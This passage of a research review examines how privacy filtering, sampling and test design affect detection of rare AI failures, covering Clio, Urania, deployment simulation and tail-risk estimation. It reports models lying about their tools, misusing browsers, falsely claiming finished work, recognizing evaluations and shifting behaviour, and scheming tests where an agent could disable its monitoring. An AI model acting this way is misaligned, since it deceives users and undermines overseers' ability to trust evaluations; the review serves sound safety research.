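Clio has helped the team find abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a spam operation. Anthropic banned the accounts. The team also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections.

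Researchers have also used private summaries to find mistakes in safety classifiers. They had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was in a sample of 500,000, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

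These were all patterns repeated across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't pick out something that happens only once, such as a single case of extreme misuse, however serious the consequences, and that it can't prove a behavior is absent.

Keeping small clusters doesn't solve this problem, because a rare request may never get a cluster of its own. Suppose a cluster contains 95 chemistry homework questions and five similar-looking requests for help with a dangerous synthesis. The model that names the cluster is given half of the summaries, which would include two or three of the dangerous requests on average. It is instructed to write a title that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two, so the title would probably mention only homework. If the dangerous requests had the maximum concern rating of 5 and the rest had the minimum of 1, the cluster's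 average would be only 1.2.

The safety team could reduce this problem by first selecting the conversations that a model rates as most concerning, then clustering only those. This would also work for a harm nobody had named in advance, as long as the model rated it as concerning. In a test on 200 conversations, the model's ratings agreed fairly well with human judgment (rank correlation 0.84).

Clio's findings also depend on the question it is set to answer about each conversation. If the question is only what users requested, calculator hacking would appear as a cluster of arithmetic questions, with no sign that the model had misused its web browser. If the question is what the model did wrong, the clusters would exaggerate how often things go wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that when a question assumes there is a problem,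 Claude will find one in every conversation, however minor, and recommends allowing "nothing notable" as an answer.

### What outside researchers receive

Anthropic still uses Clio, now under the name Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations. The groups received cluster descriptions and counts but no conversations, and Anthropic dropped clusters below its minimum sizes. If Claude had failures as rare as the self-harm replies in ChatGPT, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about nine of them.

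Anthropic also redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the clusters in each study. It says it shared most evidence of misuse and withheld only descriptions of how people got around its safeguards. That is a sensible precaution, but evaluators looking for new jailbreaks would need those descriptions.

Mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside groups first tested their questions on WildChat, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

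Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot's results and failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially", which will hide more of the rare topics from outside researchers.

### How Urania adds a guarantee

Urania, by Liu and colleagues, replaces Clio's informal protections with DP at each stage where information about the conversations could leak. A language model summarizes each conversation, and the system converts the summary into an embedding. A DP algorithm then chooses the cluster centers, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest center without publishing the assignments. The system adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that fall below a cutoff, much as in the noisy-count method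 described earlier.

For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of the summaries and picks up to five keywords for each summary from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. Another language model then describes the cluster using only these keywords. It isn't given any conversations, so it can't repeat a user's words, even if the user wrote instructions telling it to.

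The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the cluster centers, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts, plus the ε for building the keyword list if that list comes from private data. The privacy unit is a conversation, not a user.

The keyword list is another obstacle for rare topics. A cluster about an unusual kind of misuse could pass the size cutoff and still get a vague description because none of the 200 keywords fits. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether the chatbot speaks Russian. The non-private summary is "Russian Language Support and Communication", while the private one is "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

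Some losses are unrelated to privacy. The prompt for the first step includes an instruction to ignore conversations that aren't in English, although at least one in Portuguese got through. Urania can also produce false topics. If noise pushes an empty cluster above the cutoff, the system gives it random keywords and describes it like any other.

### Three measures that seem to disagree

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because Clio's code isn't public, they built a simplified version of it and compared its summaries with Urania's. The table shows their main results, where each total ε is the sum of its parts.

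| Total ε | Clusters | Topic coverage | Mean similarity | Judges preferring the private summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | – | 0.907 | 0.759 | – |
| 17 | about 3,700 | 0.723 | 0.750 | 62% |
| 14 | about 3,300 | 0.461 | 0.749 | 65% |
| 8 | – | 0.271 | 0.748 | 69% |
| 5 | about 300 | 0.078 | 0.774 | 64% |

At the strictest privacy setting, Urania's summaries covered only about 8 percent of the topics in the non-private ones. Yet similarity was slightly higher than without privacy, and language-model judges still usually preferred the private summaries. With other keyword lists, the judges preferred the private summaries in up to 70 percent of comparisons.

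These results are compatible because each measure covers a different part of the data. Topic coverage measures how many of the topics in the non-private summaries also appear in the private ones, so losing even a small topic lowers the score. Similarity is calculated by matching each private summary to the closest non-private one, which leaves out topics that have disappeared. The judges compared the two summaries for randomly chosen conversations, most of which are about common topics.

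Suppose a log has eight topics with 10,000 conversations each and 92 topics with 100 each. A system that keeps only the eight large topics covers 8 percent of the topics. Each topic it keeps still has a close match in the non-private summaries, so similarity stays high. About 90 percent of randomly chosen conversations belong to one of the kept topics, so a judge would rarely notice the missing topics.

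The judges' preference is also weak evidence of quality. When a language model scored each summary on its own from 1 to 5, both kinds averaged below 1.4. Liu and colleagues suspect that the judges favored broad descriptions because they seemed comprehensive, and that people might notice the missing detail.

Most of the damage seems to come from choosing the cluster centers. With stronger privacy, the algorithm finds fewer usable centers and places many of them far from any conversations. When the total ε dropped from 17 to 14, the number of clusters fell by 11 percent but topic coverage fell by 36 percent. Liu and colleagues say the algorithm may systematically exclude certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't determine which topics it lost. A better clustering algorithm might recover some of them.

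Nobody has measured whether Urania loses misuse topics in particular. Common misuse probably survives at looser privacy settings. Tamkin and colleagues found a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content when they ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, and one of Urania's broad topics on the same data mentions harmful content. Rare misuse is more likely to disappear, since a small group of conversations has little influence on where Urania places its cluster centers. Researchers could test this with public data by checking whether any private summary mentions self-harm, the subject of 863 flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

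### Urania in use

Google has since used Urania on its own logs. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini. The researchers excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, which left about 800 clusters, and report a total ε of at most 0.04.

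The noise may not have overwhelmed the results despite such a small ε, because the study used a random sample of conversations. Sampling strengthens privacy, since any given conversation is probably left out. For example, if each conversation has a 2 percent chance of inclusion, an analysis with ε = 1 on the sample has an ε of about 0.034 for the full log. But sampling also removes rare cases. At that rate, 500 conversations about a rare kind of misuse would shrink to about ten, too few to meet a minimum of 50. The paper doesn't report its sampling rate.

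Tucker-Ray and colleagues wanted to describe ordinary use, and their filtering also made them less likely to find anything unexpected. They discarded conversations that fit none of five categories, which included marketing and education. Among recreational uses, they kept only clusters that matched trends already known from the press, social media and blogs.

### The case for accepting these losses

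Less formal protections can fail. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in a set of 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, they exposed planted strings in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta did not test Clio, which tells its models to leave out identifying details. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an attack could make a local copy of Clio leak private medical facts, though only for about 2 percent of targeted users in a log of 100,000 conversations with Claude models. Anthropic considers this kind of attack extremely difficult in practice, but Annamalai and colleagues doubt that its privacy audit rules the attack out.

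Mehta stopped the leaks by dropping clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and removing anything that looked like an identifier. This cut the number of published clusters by 41 percent, from 54 to 32. The lost clusters contained only about 7 percent of the planted strings, so they probably held a similar share of the conversations, or about ten conversations per cluster. As with Urania, losing many topics hardly changed an average. The average similarity of conversations within a cluster rose from 0.653 to 0.662.

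The minimum size may not have been necessary in that experiment. Mehta applied both defenses together, and the removal step used patterns designed to match the planted strings, so that step alone might have stopped the leaks. It would be less effective against a description that identifies someone without using a name or number.

The evidence that DP prevents leaks better than Clio's approach is also limited. Liu and colleagues tested whether an observer could tell from the summaries that a log of 100 conversations included a sensitive one. The observer's AUC was 0.53 with Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 with the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is random guessing. With only 200 runs, chance could easily explain the difference. The stronger argument for DP is its proof, which doesn't depend on how well a language model follows instructions.

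### More data helps only with some cutoffs

As with the noisy count, a cutoff based on a number of conversations matters less as the log grows. More than a billion people use chatbots each month, so the largest companies have enough data for many rare topics to pass such a cutoff.

The clusters also have to be small enough to separate those topics. In the Gemini study, clusters averaged about 2,500 conversations, so a topic with 50 examples would make up 2 percent of an average cluster and might not appear in its description. Tamkin and colleagues use more clusters for larger datasets. With an average of 100 conversations per cluster, a log of 50 million conversations would have 500,000 clusters, and someone would still have to find the important one among them.

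When a privacy cutoff is set as a share of the data, collecting more data doesn't reveal the categories below it. *AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes a system that deliberately hides rare events because they can identify people and reveal sensitive knowledge. It suppresses every category below a set frequency, 1 percent in the paper's simulation, and adds noise to reports of the more common ones. At that threshold, the system could hide almost 10,000 examples of one kind of misuse in a log of a million conversations, and almost ten million in a log of a billion. Self-harm conversations make up less than 0.1 percent of LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the same threshold would hide them.

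The simulation had only 1,000 users and 20 categories, four of them rare. Gaikwad argues that rare events get almost perfect privacy, but the paper's own formula gives little support for this at that size. It limits the chance of telling one rare category from another to

e^(−2n(α − μ)²)

where n is the number of users, α is the threshold and μ is the category's true frequency. With 1,000 users, a threshold of 1 percent and a frequency of 0.25 percent, the limit is 89 percent.

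Gaikwad acknowledges that a practical system would need to distinguish sensitive events from merely uncommon ones. A frequency threshold can't do this, because it would hide both a question about someone's unusual illness and an unusual request for help with a cyberattack.

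## Evaluation sets built from real, public and synthetic prompts

Summaries of chat logs can suggest what to test, but an evaluator needs a set of prompts to see how a new model behaves. The size of the set and the prompts it leaves out determine how rare a failure it can reveal.

### What a clean result rules out

If an evaluator tests n randomly chosen prompts and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". At that rate, a test would find no failures only about 5 percent of the time, because the chance of no failures in n trials at failure rate p is about e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3. After a million replies without a failure, the rate could still be about 3 per million, or 3,000 failures per billion replies.

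A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 9.5 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of 1 million. If a privacy filter had removed nine tenths of the conversations that trigger it, the chance would be about 1 percent. If no failures appeared, the rule of three would give the same upper limit on the failure rate with or without the filter, because the limit applies only to the traffic that was sampled. An evaluator who didn't know about the filter would be just as confident in the result, even though the filtered sample was much less likely to contain the failure.

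Finding a new kind of failure usually takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for misbehavior they weren't already tracking and found none. Assuming that their automated audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, they calculated that a new behavior had to occur about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies for them to find it reliably.

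Mistakes by the judge, the model that labels the replies, also matter more when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds 10 false alarms per 100,000 replies. That is nearly three times the rate of self-harm failures that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of how well prompts from real traffic predict a new model's failures. In their method, deployment simulation, the new model writes the next reply in a random sample of recent de-identified conversations. A judge checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hate, self-harm content and lying about tools. After the release, they measure the same behaviors in real traffic to check the forecasts.

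OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its final forecasts after release but before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

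Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts chosen because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. When a behavior's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts.

Three of the six cases that the hard prompts got wrong concerned extremism. No model failed any of the hard prompts about extremism, so those results couldn't show a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10.

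The simulation was no more accurate on average than a much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, GPT-5.2, although it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviors. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
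| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Common behaviors dominate this average. The result for fabricated facts affected it about 700 times as much as the result for self-harm, and without fabricated facts the simulation would have beaten the simple forecast overall. The simulation did better than the forecast for eight of the ten behaviors that occurred fewer than 20 times per 100,000 replies, but for only three of the ten more common ones. Several of these differences are tiny, but the overall result is a poor guide to how well the method handles rare failures.

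The simulation also beat the simple forecast, which assumes no change, for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers can't know in advance which behaviors will change this much, but safety teams most need to hear about these changes, and the simple forecast always misses them.

### Why the calculator forecast was so far off

The largest error was for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

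To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. This kept the prompts and the model the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. They found that the environment caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

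They suspect that the main problem was software. The simulation ran the model through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT users, a difference they have since fixed. Even prompts that contain everything needed to trigger a failure can therefore fail to trigger it if the model's tools don't work as they do in real use.

Tools are hard to simulate because their results depend on files, websites and other things that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a second model to generate the tools' responses and a third to distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. At first, the third model picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. When the second model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples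 of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give.

### What consent and product rules leave out

The simulation of ChatGPT traffic used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also left out:

- temporary chats
- conversations by OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise
- traffic from the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models
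- traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments, because of technical limits.

Some of these exclusions could hide rare failures. Someone who wants to discuss suicide, or plans to misuse the model, may be more likely than most users to choose a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing. Large-scale automated misuse would probably go through the API. Attached files can contain hidden instructions that hijack a model. Williams and colleagues don't report how failure rates differ in the excluded traffic.

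Excluding even a modest share of conversations can matter if those conversations are unusual. If a fifth of all conversations were excluded and a failure were ten times as common in them as in the rest, its true overall rate would be 2.8 times the measured rate. Comparing the forecast with rates observed after release wouldn't reveal the error, because Williams and colleagues measured those rates in traffic with the same exclusions.

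These losses come from consent and product rules, not from differential privacy (DP). Collecting more of the permitted conversations wouldn't fix them. A developer could at least report how much traffic each rule excludes and, where the rules allow it, compare failure rates.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset. Across three models, the average forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 from recent private conversations. In 63.9 percent of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

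Some errors were much larger than these averages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95 percent of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviors connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent of the whole sample contained only a greeting.

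Sample size is a separate limit. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a simulation with 100,000 prompts would contain at most one self-harm failure about 12 percent of the time, even if WildChat users were representative.

Yet old prompts can reveal failures in newer models. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use, although people had written those prompts more than a year before the model existed. The prompts didn't need to contain an example of the failure because GPT-5.1 generated new responses to them.

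No published study appears to have run a deployment simulation from a DP synthetic copy of chat logs. Such a copy tends to keep common topics and lose specific facts, so it might still reveal failures that occur on ordinary questions, but it would be much less likely to reveal failures that only unusual requests trigger. Researchers could test this by making a DP copy of WildChat, running the same models on the original and the copy, and comparing the failures.

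### Tests written for severe cases

Synthetic and handwritten tests can include situations that almost never occur in real traffic. A developer can test how an agent behaves when it could disable its own monitoring, without waiting for a user to create that situation. They can also give every type of harm the same number of tests, however rare. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), for example, an automated system wrote 960 scenarios across 16 types of risk.

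Models can often recognize traditional tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from real use or an evaluation. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. These tests often had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or people trying out the model.

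A model may be able to recognize a test when asked without thinking about it while working. In tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation 26.8 percent of the time. The rate was 1.2 percent in tests for cheating on tasks, zero in ordinary coding and mathematics tests, and 0.018 percent in real traffic.

Recognizing a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose improved its results, and telling it a false one made them worse.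 A model that wrongly guesses the purpose of a test may therefore look less safe than it is.

The effect could go the other way in other tests, and developers don't always measure it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

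Synthetic scenarios can also be unrealistic in ways that affect the result. People rated 40 scenarios from *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of automatically generated tests for scheming, and gave an average of 3.83 for the plausibility of the setting but only 2.70 for whether the task could be solved. If a task can't be solved honestly, a model that breaks the rules may be reacting to the broken task. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, two people reviewed 160 generated scenarios and agreed on whether each was acceptable 91.9 percent of the time. This agreement shows that they applied similar standards, but it doesn't establish that the scenarios resemble real use.

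Despite these problems, real and synthetic prompts can produce similar rankings of models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating safety audits, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. They warn that both rankings may mainly reflect common problems, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare, severe failures Petri was designed to find. The close agreement therefore doesn't show that either test measures those rare failures well.

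### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get its help, so it doesn't matter how often users make such requests. Experts usually write the tasks, because writing a useful question, such as one about making a pathogen, takes specialist knowledge. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI designed questions with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous biological agents. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. An AI system graded the answers, and a biosecurity expert checked its grading.

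These tests don't need anyone's chat records, so DP seldom affects them directly. Private training could still change the results by changing the model. If a model trained with DP never learned a rare but dangerous fact, it would correctly score lower on the test. Chat logs can also influence which capabilities a developer tests, so private summaries that hide a new kind of misuse could delay a test for it.

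Refusals are a bigger obstacle than privacy. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's released models always refused the long biological questions and so scored about 0 percent, while human experts scored about 20 percent. Because that score doesn't measure what the models know, OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse. Those versions appeared able to combine information relevant to all five stages.

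A model that refuses dangerous requests may also make the reverse mistake and produce dangerous work when a request looks harmless. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a benchmark in which a model's refusals poorly predicted how risky its protein designs were. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests for both mistakes. Fourteen experts wrote 61 tests based on legitimate research and 46 fictional high-risk tests whose danger is hard to spot from the request alone. Most of the tests include files, such as genetic sequences, that the model has to inspect.

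Expert-written tests are often small. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* introduces a set of questions about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. Twelve experts with PhDs answered 52 of them, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, 54 percent, as the threshold for concern. If a model scored 54 percent on those 52 questions, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so the test could detect only a large gap between the model and the experts.

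A written test may also be a poor measure of success in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that scores can be too high if a model saw similar questions in training. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends testing separate steps toward causing harm and comparing the results with human scores, so that evaluators can estimate whether a model could complete the whole process.

Developers therefore look at many results together. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model has capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. It based this partly on weaknesses that had already led it to the same conclusion about an earlier model. Losing a few rare prompts from a chat dataset would have little effect on such a judgment.

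### When models write the test questions

Experts are expensive, so developers may want to have a model write capability tests instead. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compared model-written questions with human-written ones in two reading tests, one about negation and one about numbers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions from the same kinds of passages, using instructions that the researchers had improved over many rounds. One of the researchers judged 73 percent of the model's negation questions and 89 percent of its number questions valid.

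Natural language processing researchers often preferred the model's questions because they followed the guidelines more closely. But these questions were usually easier, even after the team removed invalid and ambiguous ones. The table shows scores in percent. For negation, a model had to answer a question correctly for all four versions of a passage. For numbers, the score measures how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones.

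| Model tested | Negation, human-written | Negation, model-written | Numbers, human-written | Numbers, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |

Llama scored highest on the human-written negation questions and lowest on the model-written ones. Gill and colleagues conclude that model-written tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. The evidence that the ranking changes is thin, because the percentages imply only 43 or 44 groups of questions in each set. The five models ranked in the same order on both sets of number questions. There is stronger evidence that the model-written questions are easier, since all five models scored at least 16 points higher on the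 model-written number questions.

The models in this study are old, and current ones can probably write harder questions. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) describes a method for doing this, but people didn't check every problem, and some of the wording was unnatural. No published study appears to compare model-written and expert-written tests of dangerous capabilities. If the model-written tests were too easy, they would overstate what a model can do, and new models would soon all score near the maximum. A generator might also leave out a difficult practical step it has no information about, so a model could pass the test without being able to complete the real task.

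### Sampling risky cases and correcting the estimate

An evaluator can deliberately select risky cases and then correct the estimated failure rates for that selection. This makes it possible to cover rare failures as a targeted test does, while still estimating how often they occur in real traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest this method for failures too rare for their simulation.

Suppose a classifier marks 1 percent of conversations as risky, and the model fails in one of every 1,000 risky conversations and never in the others. Its overall failure rate is then 1 per 100,000. A random sample of 20,000 conversations has an 82 percent chance of containing no failures. If the evaluator instead takes 10,000 risky conversations and 10,000 others, the sample should contain about ten failures.

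Dividing those ten failures by 20,000 would give a rate of 50 per 100,000, which is fifty times too high. To correct this, the evaluator weights each group by its share of real traffic:

0.01 × 10/10,000 + 0.99 × 0/10,000 = 1 per 100,000

This estimate is right, but less certain than it looks. By the rule of three, if 10,000 ordinary conversations contain no failures, the failure rate among such conversations could still be as high as 30 per 100,000. A single failure among them would raise the overall estimate from 1 to about 11 per 100,000. To lower that limit to 1 per 100,000, the evaluator would have to test about 300,000 ordinary conversations. The method therefore saves the most work when the evaluator has good reason to think the classifier catches nearly all the risky cases.

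A weak classifier does little to help evaluators find failures. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. An evaluator who sampled only from them would need about half as many conversations to find the same number of violations, but would miss failures that users never notice.

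### Rare replies to the same request

Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can get a safe reply thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always used the most likely next word. With normal randomness and 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them.

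Generating so many replies takes a lot of compute, so they changed the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, then corrected for the change. If q(x) is the altered model's probability of writing reply x and p(x) is the original model's, each harmful reply counts as p(x)/q(x) failures instead of 1. For example, a harmful reply that has a one in 100 chance in the altered model and a one in a million chance in the original counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The average over all the altered model's replies estimates the original model's failure rate.

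This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than generating replies from the original model, and about 500 were enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort toward unfinished replies that seem likely to end in a failure. Their method also uses the model's internal activity.

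Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A typical rewording would have less effect, but a synthetic prompt can keep the meaning of a rare request and still give a very different estimate of the risk.

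### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Requests that haven't yet caused a failure can still help predict one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each request in a small test is to produce a harmful reply. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of requests.

Their method relies on a regular pattern in the tail. If p is the probability for the riskiest request among n, then −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from −8 to −6, three quarters of its size, and if the pattern holds, it will shrink by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have a probability of about 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 1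 in 32,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 2,400.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. For efficiency, most of their tests measured the probability of one harmful answer, so they missed other ways of giving the same information.

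The forecast assumes that future requests will come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may break this assumption by adapting to the model. Privacy filtering could also break it. The forecast depends on just ten requests, so a filter that removed mainly the riskiest requests would probably make the forecast too low, even if it left 99 percent of the data untouched.

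The problem is harder to see with artificial prompts, because a rate can be calculated correctly and still have little to do with real use. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into prompts and search in stages for those that cause increasingly extreme behavior. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the final behavior has a probability of one in 1,000. The method needs as few as 200 queries and works without access to a model's weights. The researchers tested it on replies that were far too long or repetitive, and warn that its probabilities don't estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use.

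All weighted estimates also require that every kind of case that can cause a failure has some chance of being sampled. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) states this condition formally and mixes ordinary cases into its risky sample, which keeps any single case from getting an enormous weight. If consent rules, a privacy threshold or a synthetic generator has removed a kind of conversation completely, its chance of selection is zero, and weighting cannot correct for its absence. Evaluators can write examples to test whether the model fails on them, but they would need some access to the original traffic to learn how often such cases occur.
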